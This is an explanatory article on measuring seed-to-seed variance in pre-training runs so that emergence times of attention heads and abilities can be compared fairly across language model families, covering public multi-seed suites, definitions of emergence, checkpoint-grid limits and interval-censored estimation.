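# Seed-to-seed variance as a baseline for comparing training trajectories across language model families

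## What a seed changes, and why one run per family is not enough

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, starts from random weights. At each step, the network processes a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step. Many developers publish only the last checkpoint, but a few also publish earlier ones, so researchers who could never afford the training can study when a model acquired an ability or internal mechanism.

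Much of this work uses Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI with ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each training run took 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens a step and 300 billion in all (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per run: the starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. Such a list of steps is a checkpoint grid, and it limits how precisely anyone can date an event. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, for example, so nobody can see what happened during those 2.1 billion (2.1B) tokens. Other grids begin much later. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes after 2B tokens (Xu, 2026, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*).

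A training trajectory is the series of values a researcher gets by applying the same measure to each checkpoint of one run. A model family is a set of models that a developer builds to one design and releases together, such as Pythia or OLMo. A recipe is everything about a training run except the random choices: architecture, size, corpus, tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), optimiser and schedule. Each size of Pythia is therefore a separate recipe, and the original release contains exactly one run of each.

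### What researchers date

Most of these events involve attention heads. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, consists of layers that each contain several heads. At every position in a text, a head assigns the current and earlier tokens attention weights that sum to one, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A circuit is a set of components, such as heads, that together perform some function.

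A previous-token head attends mainly to the token before the current one. Trott (2025) calls it a "1-back head" in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He measures the share of a head's attention that goes from each token to the one before it, averaged over a sentence, excluding the first token.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" appears again, the head makes "Petrov" a more likely continuation. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the identity of the token before it so that the induction head can search for a match. Together, the two heads form an induction circuit.

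An attention sink is a pattern in which a head places most of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Sinks don't obviously help with the current prediction, but they are common in trained models, and researchers determine when they appear in the same way as for the other heads.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text, to test what information they carry. For example, van der Wal and colleagues combine a token's activations from all layers and train a probe to predict the token's part of speech. High accuracy shows that the probe can extract this information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

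The emergence time of any of these is the point in training at which its measure first meets a chosen criterion. For abilities, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, take one prompt with one right continuation and look for the earliest step at which the model ranks that continuation above every other token. Since they can test only the saved checkpoints, they place the event midway between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. Changing the criterion, say from "ranks first" to "has probability above one half", may move the date even for the same run, so comparing dates across two families requires the same criterion for both.

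They also need the same measure of training time. Emergence times are best stated in tokens rather than steps, because a step covers a different amount of text in different families. A thousand steps of Pythia 1B cover about 2.1B tokens, while a thousand steps of OLMoE 1B-7B, a relative of OLMo, cover about 4B by the token counts that Xu lists.

### What the seed controls

Training involves random choices, which a computer makes with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. In pre-training, the seed mainly determines the order of the data and the initial weights, which are drawn at random, typically from a bell curve around zero. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list other sources of randomness in some training setups, such as dropout, which switches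 off parts of the network at random during training.

Changing the seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. The software used to train Pythia shuffles whole documents, then packs them end to end into sequences of fixed length. Under one seed, a sequence might hold the end of a court ruling and the start of a forum thread. Under another, the same thread might follow a cooking recipe and break off at a different word. This is why van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "order of the data".

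A training run can use one seed for every source of randomness or a separate seed for each. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a "train seed" for the initial weights and a "data seed" for the shuffle. When a single seed sets both, a difference between two runs cannot be traced to either. To separate the two effects afterwards, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pairs the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data orders from the other nine, which takes ninety more full pre-training runs.

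Which random choices a seed controls also depends on the code, sometimes in ways users don't expect. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports experiments on models that process images and text. The seed controlled weight initialisation and dropout but not data shuffling, so all three runs in each group used the same batches in the same order. As the paper's appendix states, its standard deviations describe only the effect of the initial weights. Anyone who borrows a published figure for run-to-run variation should first check which random choices varied.

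### What differs when the seed does not

Two runs with the same recipe and seed can still end with different weights, mainly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces depends on the type of chip and sometimes changes from one execution to the next.

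Users can remove some of this variation. Many software libraries offer a slower, deterministic mode, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that such controls work only within one GPU architecture. Summers and Dinneen add that this low-level variation has no seed, so users can switch it on or off but cannot reproduce a particular instance of it. To build a training system that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different machines, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) also had to deal with larger discrepancies. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different random sequences from the same seed, and with conventional data-loading software, changing the number of GPUs changes the order of the batches.

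Differences in the last decimal place can grow during training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network early in training, slightly altered one copy, and trained both on identical batches with every other source of randomness switched off. Changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not. Rounding noise at the start of a run can therefore act much like a new seed.

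Hardware noise is less of a problem for comparisons between families than it may seem, because the variation among repeated runs with different seeds normally includes it, and so did the single run that a family's developer published. However, repeating a published run with its original seed on another cluster may well produce a new run instead of a copy. If the newer software has also changed a default, such as the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps), the recipe has changed as well.

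### When a gap between two families needs explaining

Suppose an event occurs at 2B tokens in the only available run of family A and at 3B tokens in the only available run of family B. The criterion is the same, and both families saved checkpoints often enough to date the event well. These two runs still can't show that A's recipe produces the event earlier, because the difference could come from the seeds.

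Suppose someone trains A's recipe four more times with new seeds. If the five dates are 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10B tokens, B's date of 3B tokens is far outside A's range, and the gap needs explaining. If they are 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0B, the gap doesn't need explaining, because A's own runs differ from each other by more than A's published run differs from B's.

The seed spread puts a number on this. It is the standard deviation of a measure across runs that differ only in seed, which is also how van der Wal and colleagues quantify the stability of training. For emergence times it helps to take natural logarithms first, because delays in training make more sense as ratios than as absolute amounts: moving from 2B to 3B tokens is the same proportional delay as moving from 20B to 30B. With n runs, emergence times t₁ to tₙ, and m for the mean of their logarithms, the seed spread is

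s = √[ Σ (ln tᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ].

For the tightly grouped dates, the seed spread s is about 0.04, so a typical run lies about 4% from the centre. For the scattered dates, s is about 0.55, so a typical run differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The gap between the two families is ln(3/2), or about 0.41, which is about ten times the seed spread for the tightly grouped dates and three quarters of it for the scattered ones.

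The example leaves out B's seed spread, which nobody has measured. The tight grouping of A's runs makes the gap interesting only if B's runs would group about as tightly. If B's recipe can put the event anywhere from 1.5B to 5B tokens, a single run with the event at 3B is weak evidence of a difference between the families, however consistent A's runs are. How large the gap must be relative to the seed spread depends on the number of runs in each family.

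*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), describes the same mistake in its own experiments. The experimenters had been comparing scores between recipes and treating every difference as an effect, assuming without testing that the same recipe would score the same twice. They compare the remedy to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length.

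### Run, recipe and cause

"Pythia forms this head earlier than OLMo" can be a claim about two runs, about two recipes, or about why the recipes differ. The wording rarely makes clear which one is meant, and each claim needs quite different evidence.

A claim that compares only two particular runs does not need additional seeds. Both sets of checkpoints exist and anyone can measure them, so the only doubts concern the measurement's criterion, test texts and checkpoint grid. Such a claim is enough for someone who intends to use those weights, but it is close to trivial as a scientific finding, since any two runs differ in something.

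A claim that one recipe shows the event earlier than another is about how their runs would tend to behave, including runs nobody has trained. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the "artifact", the particular model tested, from the "procedure" that produced it, and warn that observations of the artifact do not automatically carry over to the procedure. Trott describes a published model as one sample from the population of models that its design could have yielded. With one sample from each of two populations, a researcher can measure the distance between the samples but not how widely either population varies. Training with several seeds provides a way to measure that variation, which is the purpose of the PolyPythias runs.

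Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B differ in much more than their training corpus, although Xu writes that comparing them "isolates the corpus" because both are dense models (models that use all their weights on every token) of similar size trained on different text. By Xu's account, Pythia follows the GPT-NeoX design and has 8 attention heads per layer, while OLMo follows the Llama design and has 16. Pythia trained on 300B tokens and OLMo on roughly 3,000B, so at 2B tokens Pythia has completed about 0.7% of its training and OLMo under 0.1%, which may well put them at different points of their learning-rate schedules. Any of these differences could change when an event occurs in training, so a gap between the two models may have causes other than the corpus.

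Even a hundred seeds per model would show only that the recipes differ in timing, not whether the corpus, the architecture or the schedule is responsible. Isolating the effect of the corpus requires changing it while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. The DataDecide models come close to allowing this, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses them to compare OLMo models that share their initial weights but not their training text. Even there, one run per corpus would not be enough, because the two runs might have differed as much on the same text.

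## Choosing a suite of repeated runs

Few researchers can afford to repeat a pre-training run, so most measurements of seed spread use runs others have published. For work on timing, a suite must contain several runs of one recipe, with checkpoints from throughout training. Only a handful of public releases meet both conditions, and most of their models are far smaller than the ones people usually compare.

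### The public suites

The largest suite for this purpose is PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) nine more times each with new seeds, making ten runs per size with the originals. Every run trains on the Pile, a collection of English documents, and saves checkpoints at the same 154 steps as Pythia. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The suite stops at 410 million weights because of the cost of computing.

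The nine new runs at each size used the standard Pile. The paper by van der Wal and colleagues lists the standard 14M and 31M models with them, but the online collection instead lists models trained on a deduplicated Pile, which has repeated documents removed. Using a deduplicated model as the tenth seed would mix the effect of a different corpus into the seed spread. At 410M, the loss (the model's prediction error) spiked during training under seeds 3 and 4, so users should decide whether to count those runs as ordinary seeds before they look at any results. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to save computing, so its five runs at 410M include the spike under seed 3 but not the one under seed 4.

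Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained GPT-2 models at two sizes, with five seeds per size. The runs used OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and have about 600 checkpoints each. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, give the sizes as 117M and 345M (other sources count the same models as 124M and 355M) and the length as 400,000 steps of about 0.5M tokens, or 210B tokens in all. They excluded seed 21 because of a known problem with its larger model, leaving four seeds per size. They also found an outlying checkpoint at step 256,000 of another of the larger runs. A single odd checkpoint can make a change appear to happen at the wrong step, so plotting each run's whole trajectory is worthwhile before dating any changes.

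Michaelov and colleagues also trained their own suite, Parc, to compare architectures. It has six seeds each of a 160M Pythia, a 130M Mamba and a 169M RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention as transformers do. All eighteen models were trained on OpenWebText with the same tokenizer for 4,000 steps of about 0.5M tokens, and each has 73 checkpoints. Each seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, and the three architectures share the same six seeds. Under seed 3, for example, Pythia and Mamba process the same sequences at the same steps. Subtracting one architecture's result from another's within each seed therefore removes some of the variation that comes from the data.

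The MultiBERTs suite has the most runs of a single recipe, with 25 final BERT-base models. BERT is an encoder, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so its runs are a poor guide to when a next-token predictor learns something. The suite also includes intermediate checkpoints for only five of the runs, with 28 for each.

DataDecide is the only one of these suites that reaches 1B weights. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) built it to find out whether small experiments can predict the best pre-training data. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of its OLMo-style 1B models that shared the initial weights but not the corpus, the corpus but not the initial weights, or neither, so at least two initialisations must exist for the same corpus. They also used intermediate checkpoints. These models are not repeats of the published OLMo 1B run. A user should first check how many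 seeds and checkpoints each corpus has, and whether a new seed also changes the data order.

| Suite | Runs per recipe | Sizes | Corpus | Checkpoints per run | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10 | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | The Pile | 154 over 143,000 steps of 2.1M tokens | Initial weights and batch composition |
| PolyPythias, "data-seed" | 3, plus the original | 160M | The Pile | 154, as above | Batch composition |
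| PolyPythias, "weight-seed" | 3, plus the original | 160M | The Pile | 154, as above | Supposedly the initial weights, but see below |
| Mistral project GPT-2 | 5 | 117M, 345M | OpenWebText | About 600 over 400,000 steps of 0.5M tokens | The run's seed; check the code for what it sets |
| Parc | 6 per architecture | 160M Pythia, 130M Mamba, 169M RWKV | OpenWebText | 73 over 4,000 steps of 0.5M tokens | Initial weights and data order |
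| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT-base | Wikipedia and books | 28 intermediate, for 5 runs only | Initial weights and data order |
| DataDecide | At least 2 | 1B (the largest) | Several | Several; check for each corpus | Initial weights, and possibly data order |

Other groups have repeated larger runs, but outsiders may not be able to examine them. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B by Madaan and colleagues (2024), each with 210B tokens of training and 21 intermediate checkpoints, none of them public. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of a model with 1.3B weights and 100B tokens of training, and finds that benchmark accuracy still varies substantially when the data order stays fixed and only the initial weights change. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) has three seeds for each of two training methods at 3B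 weights. Its other configurations have one run each, because the 3B experiments alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens. Published scores from such runs help to estimate how much final performance varies, but outside researchers can't tell when an event occurred during training unless the developers share intermediate checkpoints.

### Why "data order" is inexact for PolyPythias

In PolyPythias, changing the data order also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. This affects how much context the model has when it predicts a given token.

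Two seeds can split the same 3,000-token document differently across sequences of 2,048 tokens. Under one seed, the document might begin after 1,500 tokens of other text, so that only its first 548 tokens fit in that sequence and the rest continues in the next two. When the model learns to predict the document's 600th token, its only context is the preceding 51 tokens. Under another seed, the document might begin after 100 tokens of other text, and the model would have all 599 earlier tokens of the document as context. If a name appears at token 300 and again at token 600, an induction head can match the earlier occurrence only in the second run.

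A difference between two PolyPythias runs that looks like an effect of data order may therefore come partly from these changes of context. Projects that reorder fixed sequences make a milder change, so their estimates may well be smaller. Because of the packing, two runs also have no training examples in common, so any analysis of individual examples needs that seed's document index. The release includes these indices, but Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, had to skip seed 2 because its index was missing at the time.

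### The decoupled runs and their labelling error

In the main PolyPythias runs, the initial weights and the batches change together. The release includes six more runs at 160M that let users separate the two. According to its notes, three "data-seed" runs keep the initial weights of the original Pythia 160M and change the data, while three "weight-seed" runs keep the data and change the initial weights.

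The notes are wrong that the weight-seed runs use different initialisation seeds. Tang and colleagues found that these runs start from the same weights as Pythia 160M and process the same data in the same order. They differ from it only because a gradient from the start of training stayed in the optimiser's state. The three runs therefore show how far training drifts after a small early disturbance, much as the experiments of Kwok and colleagues do. The data-seed runs do share their initial weights, as the notes claim.

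This invalidates one published inference. Nishida and colleagues scored each training example by how far its update moved the model towards its final weights, then tracked which subjects supplied the most and least influential examples during training. The pattern was almost identical across the weight-seed runs, but one data-seed run differed somewhat from the others. They cautiously suggested that the pattern may be more sensitive to data order than to initial weights. But runs that share their initial weights cannot show how much those weights matter, and would be expected to agree closely. Their finding that the pattern persists when the data order changes still stands.

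To get the comparison that the release was meant to provide, Tang and colleagues trained two 160M models with new initial weights. They also retrained Pythia 160M on the same computing system, so that a change of system would not be mistaken for an effect of the seed. They were studying whether one model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for bears, to a second model trained on number sequences the first has written. The second model favoured the animal more than every control did in 97% of trials when both started as the same model, 47% when they shared initial weights but not data order, 16% when they shared data order but not initial weights, and 19% when they shared neither. Sharing initial weights therefore mattered more than sharing data order on this measure. But the measure reflects how compatible two models are, and the timing of an attention head could easily behave differently.

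### Splitting the variance between the two sources

Suppose someone has dated an event in three groups of runs and taken logarithms. Let V(both) be the variance (the squared standard deviation) across runs in which weights and data both change, V(data) the variance when only the data change, and V(weights) the variance when only the initial weights change. Let W be the variance that the initial weights cause on their own, D the variance that the data cause on their own, and R everything left over. Then, on average,

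V(both) = W + D + R

V(data) = D + R

V(weights) = W + R

and therefore

W = V(both) − V(data)

D = V(both) − V(weights)

R = V(data) + V(weights) − V(both).

R includes both interaction, meaning that a set of initial weights does well with some batches and badly with others, and rounding noise from the hardware. These runs cannot separate the two. Because R appears in both single-source groups, their variances normally add up to more than V(both).

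*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports figures that can be used in these formulas, though they measure final loss rather than a date. They come from a 300M-parameter model trained on 200M tokens, with five runs in each group. The standard deviation is 0.0082 when both seeds change, 0.0076 when only the initial weights change and 0.0072 when only the data order changes. Squaring the unrounded figures and applying the formulas gives W about 23% of the total variance, D about 14% and R about 63%. Changing either source alone produces nearly as much variation as changing both, so the variation can't be usefully attributed to one source or the other.

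*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* provides similar evidence. In its grid of ninety recombinations, a seed's original score had almost no correlation with how its initial weights performed with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order performed with other initial weights (0.02). Good results depended on the particular combination of initial weights and data order. However, each combination was run only once, so hardware noise could account for some of the apparent interaction.

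With PolyPythias, V(both) comes from the ten standard 160M runs, and V(data) from the three data-seed runs plus the original. These are enough to compute W, which requires no weight-seed runs. Computing D requires runs whose initial weights really differ while the data stays fixed, so a user would have to train such models or obtain the ones that Tang and colleagues trained. Using the released weight-seed runs instead would make V(weights) too small and D too large. Those runs can still roughly indicate how much of R appears even without a new seed.

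Estimates from such small groups are very imprecise. If the logarithms of the dates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value with four runs, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. If the ten standard runs have a seed spread of 0.20 and the four runs with common initial weights have 0.15, the formula attributes 44% of the variance to the initial weights. Even if the 0.20 were exactly right, the uncertainty in the 0.15 would allow that share to be anything from zero to about four fifths. The estimate can also come out negative, which is impossible for a variance and means that the groups are too small.

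Three runs per arm also give little evidence about which source matters more, because one arm's standard deviation would have to be about six times the other's for a conventional 5% test to tell them apart. Three runs can still show that an effect exists. If an event occurs at widely separated checkpoints in the data-seed runs, but at the same checkpoint in all three near-copies of Pythia 160M, then batch composition is enough to move the event. This wouldn't show that the event would move as much from other initial weights, because all the data-seed runs start from the same ones.

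### Matching the suite to the question

The best baseline is a set of repeated runs of one of the training recipes being compared. PolyPythias provides this for Pythia models up to 410M, and no other suite has as many runs with checkpoints throughout training. Its smallest size, 14M, is good for developing a method. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads deal with ambiguous words, develops its procedure on Pythia 14M, which it measures at all 154 checkpoints, and measures the 410M model at only 20. The 410M model is the better choice for studying abilities that smaller models never acquire, because the smaller models have no time of acquisition to measure.

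For events in the first 2B tokens or so, checkpoint spacing matters more than the number of seeds. Parc ends after about 2.1B tokens, which Pythia reaches at step 1,000. Over that stretch Parc has 73 checkpoints and Pythia has 12, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. If ten Pythia runs all first show an event at step 1,000, its actual timing could still differ between runs by nearly a factor of two. Parc can resolve differences of that size, but it doesn't cover anything after 2.1B tokens. The Mistral project's runs cover both early and late training, with a checkpoint every 0.35B tokens on average, compared with every 2B or so for most of Pythia's grid. They are a good choice for dating later events precisely, but there are only four or five seeds. Mistral and Parc both use batches a quarter the size of Pythia's, so they make four times as many weight updates over the same number of tokens.

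Parc is the natural choice for testing whether a difference between architectures exceeds seed spread. The comparison has to be of behaviour, such as how well the models predict certain words, because Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads whose emergence could be dated. DataDecide suits questions about the corpus. If only finished models matter, as in a comparison of final probe accuracy between encoders, the 25 MultiBERTs give the most precise estimate of seed spread.

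None of these suites repeats the models that researchers most often compare across families, which have 1B to 7B weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a typical comparison, follows nine models: three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3, two 7B models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia at 410M, 1.4B and 12B. It excludes models smaller than 410M because of poor performance, including four of the five PolyPythias sizes. Pythia 410M is the only one of the nine with public repeats. DataDecide's 1B models come closest, but they follow different recipes, and no known public suite covers 7B.

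## Dating an event in a single run

To compute a seed spread for an event, a researcher has to date the event in each run. A head's score typically stays near zero, climbs and then levels off, and researchers have placed "emergence" at several points on that curve. Two people who measure the same run correctly can therefore report dates that differ by a factor of two.

### Five definitions of emergence

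The simplest method dates an event to the first checkpoint where the measure exceeds a fixed threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, date induction heads this way because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations than searching for the sharpest rise. Their measure is the prefix-matching score. The model receives a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, and the score is the average attention a head gives from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

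The threshold has to mean the same thing in both models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, calculate that a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from random attention with a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 with sixteen. Noise can also push a single checkpoint over the threshold too early, so Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, requires two consecutive passing evaluations in his own training runs.

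Other researchers set the threshold at a fraction of the value that the model eventually reaches. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right word. They fit an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal and date the word's acquisition to the point halfway between chance and the model's best value. A relative threshold helps when two models have different best values, but it makes the date depend on events much later in training. Howe had committed to a threshold of 50% of each run's maximum, but switched to absolute criteria after an outlier late in one Pythia run made that rule fail. A single S-curve can also fail if learning happens in two stages, so *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) fits a double S-curve. It also averages the dates from ten cut-offs so that no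 single one decides the result.

The steepest-rise approach needs no threshold. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest upward bend in a measure f, which is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This compares the rise over the next Δ steps with the rise over the previous Δ. The researcher has to choose Δ, and interpolate if there is no checkpoint at that distance. The method also amplifies noise. If each score has an independent error of 0.01, the expression has an error of about 0.024. Trott's onset measure for previous-token heads is likewise based on rapid change instead of a fixed level.

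Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the whole curve, one each for the flat start, the climb and the plateau, and take the point where the first two lines meet as the emergence point. The date doesn't depend on any single checkpoint and can fall between two checkpoints. But the fit assumes that the curve has those three phases, and the emergence point marks the start of the climb, when the head may still be weak.

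The last definition, which Baherwani and colleagues use, is the first correct prediction. It is easy to interpret but misses earlier progress. As Aoyama and colleagues point out, a model can move the right token from 50,257th place to second without any change in accuracy. In their example run, accuracy rose slightly later than the continuous scores.

The delay grows when an answer has several parts. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a model that gets each of r steps right with probability q, given that the earlier steps were right, gets the whole answer right with probability q^r. For ten steps, raising q from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. The success rate appears to jump suddenly even though each step improved only modestly.

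### One trajectory, three dates

Consider an invented run with a checkpoint every billion tokens, in which the best induction head scores as follows.

| Tokens (B) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 100 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.10, the event occurs at 4B tokens. With a threshold of half the final value, it occurs at 6B, where the score first exceeds 0.42. With Δ = 1B, the sharpest bend is at 3B. The score rises by 0.02 in the billion tokens before that checkpoint and by 0.15 in the billion after it, and no other checkpoint has a larger difference.

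Each date also depends on choices within the definition. Raising the threshold to 0.30 moves the first date from 4B to 5B. If the developer had stopped training at 8B, half the final value would have been 0.31, and the second date would have moved from 6B to 5B even though the first 8B tokens of training were the same. Fraction-of-final dates are therefore risky for comparing a family trained on 300B tokens with one trained on 3,000B.

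The same thing happens with real models. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the emergence point from the batch size and context length. For Pythia's settings, it gives about 0.8B tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox applied a threshold to Pythia's saved checkpoints and dated the event to about 2B tokens. Much of the gap probably arises because the first paper dates the start of a climb and the second dates the first checkpoint after a crossing. A researcher who took one family's date from each paper could easily mistake this gap for a difference between the families.

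When comparing families, it is usually safest to date the event using fixed thresholds at two or three levels. If family A reaches 0.10 first but family B reaches 0.30 first, their curves have different shapes, and which family is earlier depends on the threshold.

### The limit set by the checkpoint grid

However an event is defined, a researcher can only check for it at saved checkpoints. If a Pythia run fails a criterion at step 1,000 and passes it at step 2,000, the event happened somewhere in between, so its date is uncertain by a factor of two. The gap from step 512 to step 1,000 is almost as wide in relative terms. Later checkpoints are also a thousand steps apart, but the uncertainty is only about 10% near step 10,000 and about 1% near step 100,000.

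On the natural-log scale, the gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is ln 2, or 0.69, wide, and the gap between steps 9,000 and 10,000 is 0.11 wide. If the event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap on that scale, dating it to the midpoint gives a standard error of the width divided by √12, which is 0.20 for the earlier gap and 0.03 for the later one. The midpoint on a log scale is the geometric mean of the two steps, which is step 1,414 for the earlier gap. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) notes that coarser sampling can shift its estimated dates by a few hundred steps, which would matter far more at step 1,000 than at step 100,000.

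Reporting the first checkpoint that passes makes every date a little late, and the delay is larger when checkpoints are farther apart. Suppose the event happens at step 1,050 in two runs. The reported date is 1,100 for a run with a checkpoint every hundred steps and 2,000 for a run with Pythia's checkpoint schedule. The dates differ by nearly a factor of two only because the developers saved checkpoints at different steps.

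A coarse checkpoint grid can also make runs look more alike than they are. Howe found that five Pythia models of three sizes, some trained on the deduplicated Pile, all acquired induction between the checkpoints at 1.07B and 2.1B tokens. He considers this consistent with the training configuration determining the timing. But his own thirty small transformers, which differed only in seed, acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. That is a ratio of 1.31, so all thirty could fall within a gap as wide as Pythia's, where the ratio is about 2.

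### Recording intervals and missing events

The remedy is to record the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes, and to treat the event as lying somewhere between them. Statisticians call such a date interval-censored, an idea from survival analysis, the study of how long events take to happen. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) illustrates it with a patient who tests negative for a disease on one visit and may test positive on a later one. An event before the first observation is left-censored, and one that has not happened by the last observation is right-censored.

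| What the checkpoints show | What to record | Type of censoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 1,000, passes at step 2,000 | Between 1,000 and 2,000 | Interval |
| Already passes at the first saved step, 1,000 | Between 0 and 1,000 | Left |
| Still fails at the last step, 143,000 | After 143,000 | Right |

Howe's results for the two generations of OLMo show how wide the intervals can be. He counts a model as having induction if its advantage on repeated random text is at least 2 nats (a unit of log-probability). The first-generation model fails this test at 8B tokens and passes at 12B, a factor of 1.5. The OLMo-2 model fails at 1B and passes at 21B, a factor of 21. Because the OLMo-2 interval contains the whole first-generation interval, these dates cannot show which model acquired induction first.

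Only a measurement can show that an event is left-censored. Aoyama and Wilcox left out the BLOOM models because their checkpoints probably begin after induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues give the same reason for not using OLMo, whose first checkpoint they put at 4B tokens. Both judgements are reasonable, but Howe's first-generation OLMo model still failed his test at 8B tokens. Howe tested the model's predictions, while Aoyama and colleagues mainly scored single heads, but the first checkpoint is still worth testing before it is ruled out as too late.

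Runs in which the event never happens should also be recorded. Some small Pythia runs never learn Baherwani and colleagues' copying task, and leaving them out would make models of that size seem to learn it sooner than they do. Entering the final step as their date would have the same effect, but weaker. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026), a study of optimisers, explains that if no run in a group reaches the event, a ratio to that group compares a date with the length of the observation window. The record should also note whether the event was possible, because a one-layer transformer normally cannot form an induction head however long it trains, whereas another run might have needed only a few thousand more steps.

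A score can also fall after an event. In Howe's measurements of Pythia 70M, the prefix-matching score reached 0.93 and then dropped to 0.36 by 67B tokens. A researcher who checked only the last checkpoint against a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the event never happened.

Ordinary averages cannot handle intervals. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) warns that standard survival tools made for right-censored data can give biased results when applied naively to intervals. One alternative is to assume that the logarithms of the dates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z. A run whose event lies between steps L and R then contributes the probability

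Φ((ln R − μ)/σ) − Φ((ln L − μ)/σ).

For a left-censored run, the second term is 0, and for a right-censored run, the first is 1. Software multiplies these probabilities across runs and finds the μ and σ that make the product largest. The resulting σ estimates the seed spread while accounting for the grid.

If the event falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all ten Pythia runs, the product is largest when σ is zero, so the software's estimate will be no seed spread. However, the data only support an upper limit of about 0.3. With a σ above about 0.31, the event would fall in that gap in all ten runs less than 5% of the time, even if the gap were centred on the typical date.

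### Why ratios work better than differences

A log scale treats equal proportional delays alike. Within one recipe, it also gives the same spread whether dates are measured in steps or tokens, because converting between them multiplies every date by the same number and so shifts all the logarithms equally. Studies use different logarithm bases, so their results may need converting before they are combined. Chang and Bergen report base-10 logarithms of dates, and multiplying differences between them by about 2.3 converts them to the natural logarithms used here.

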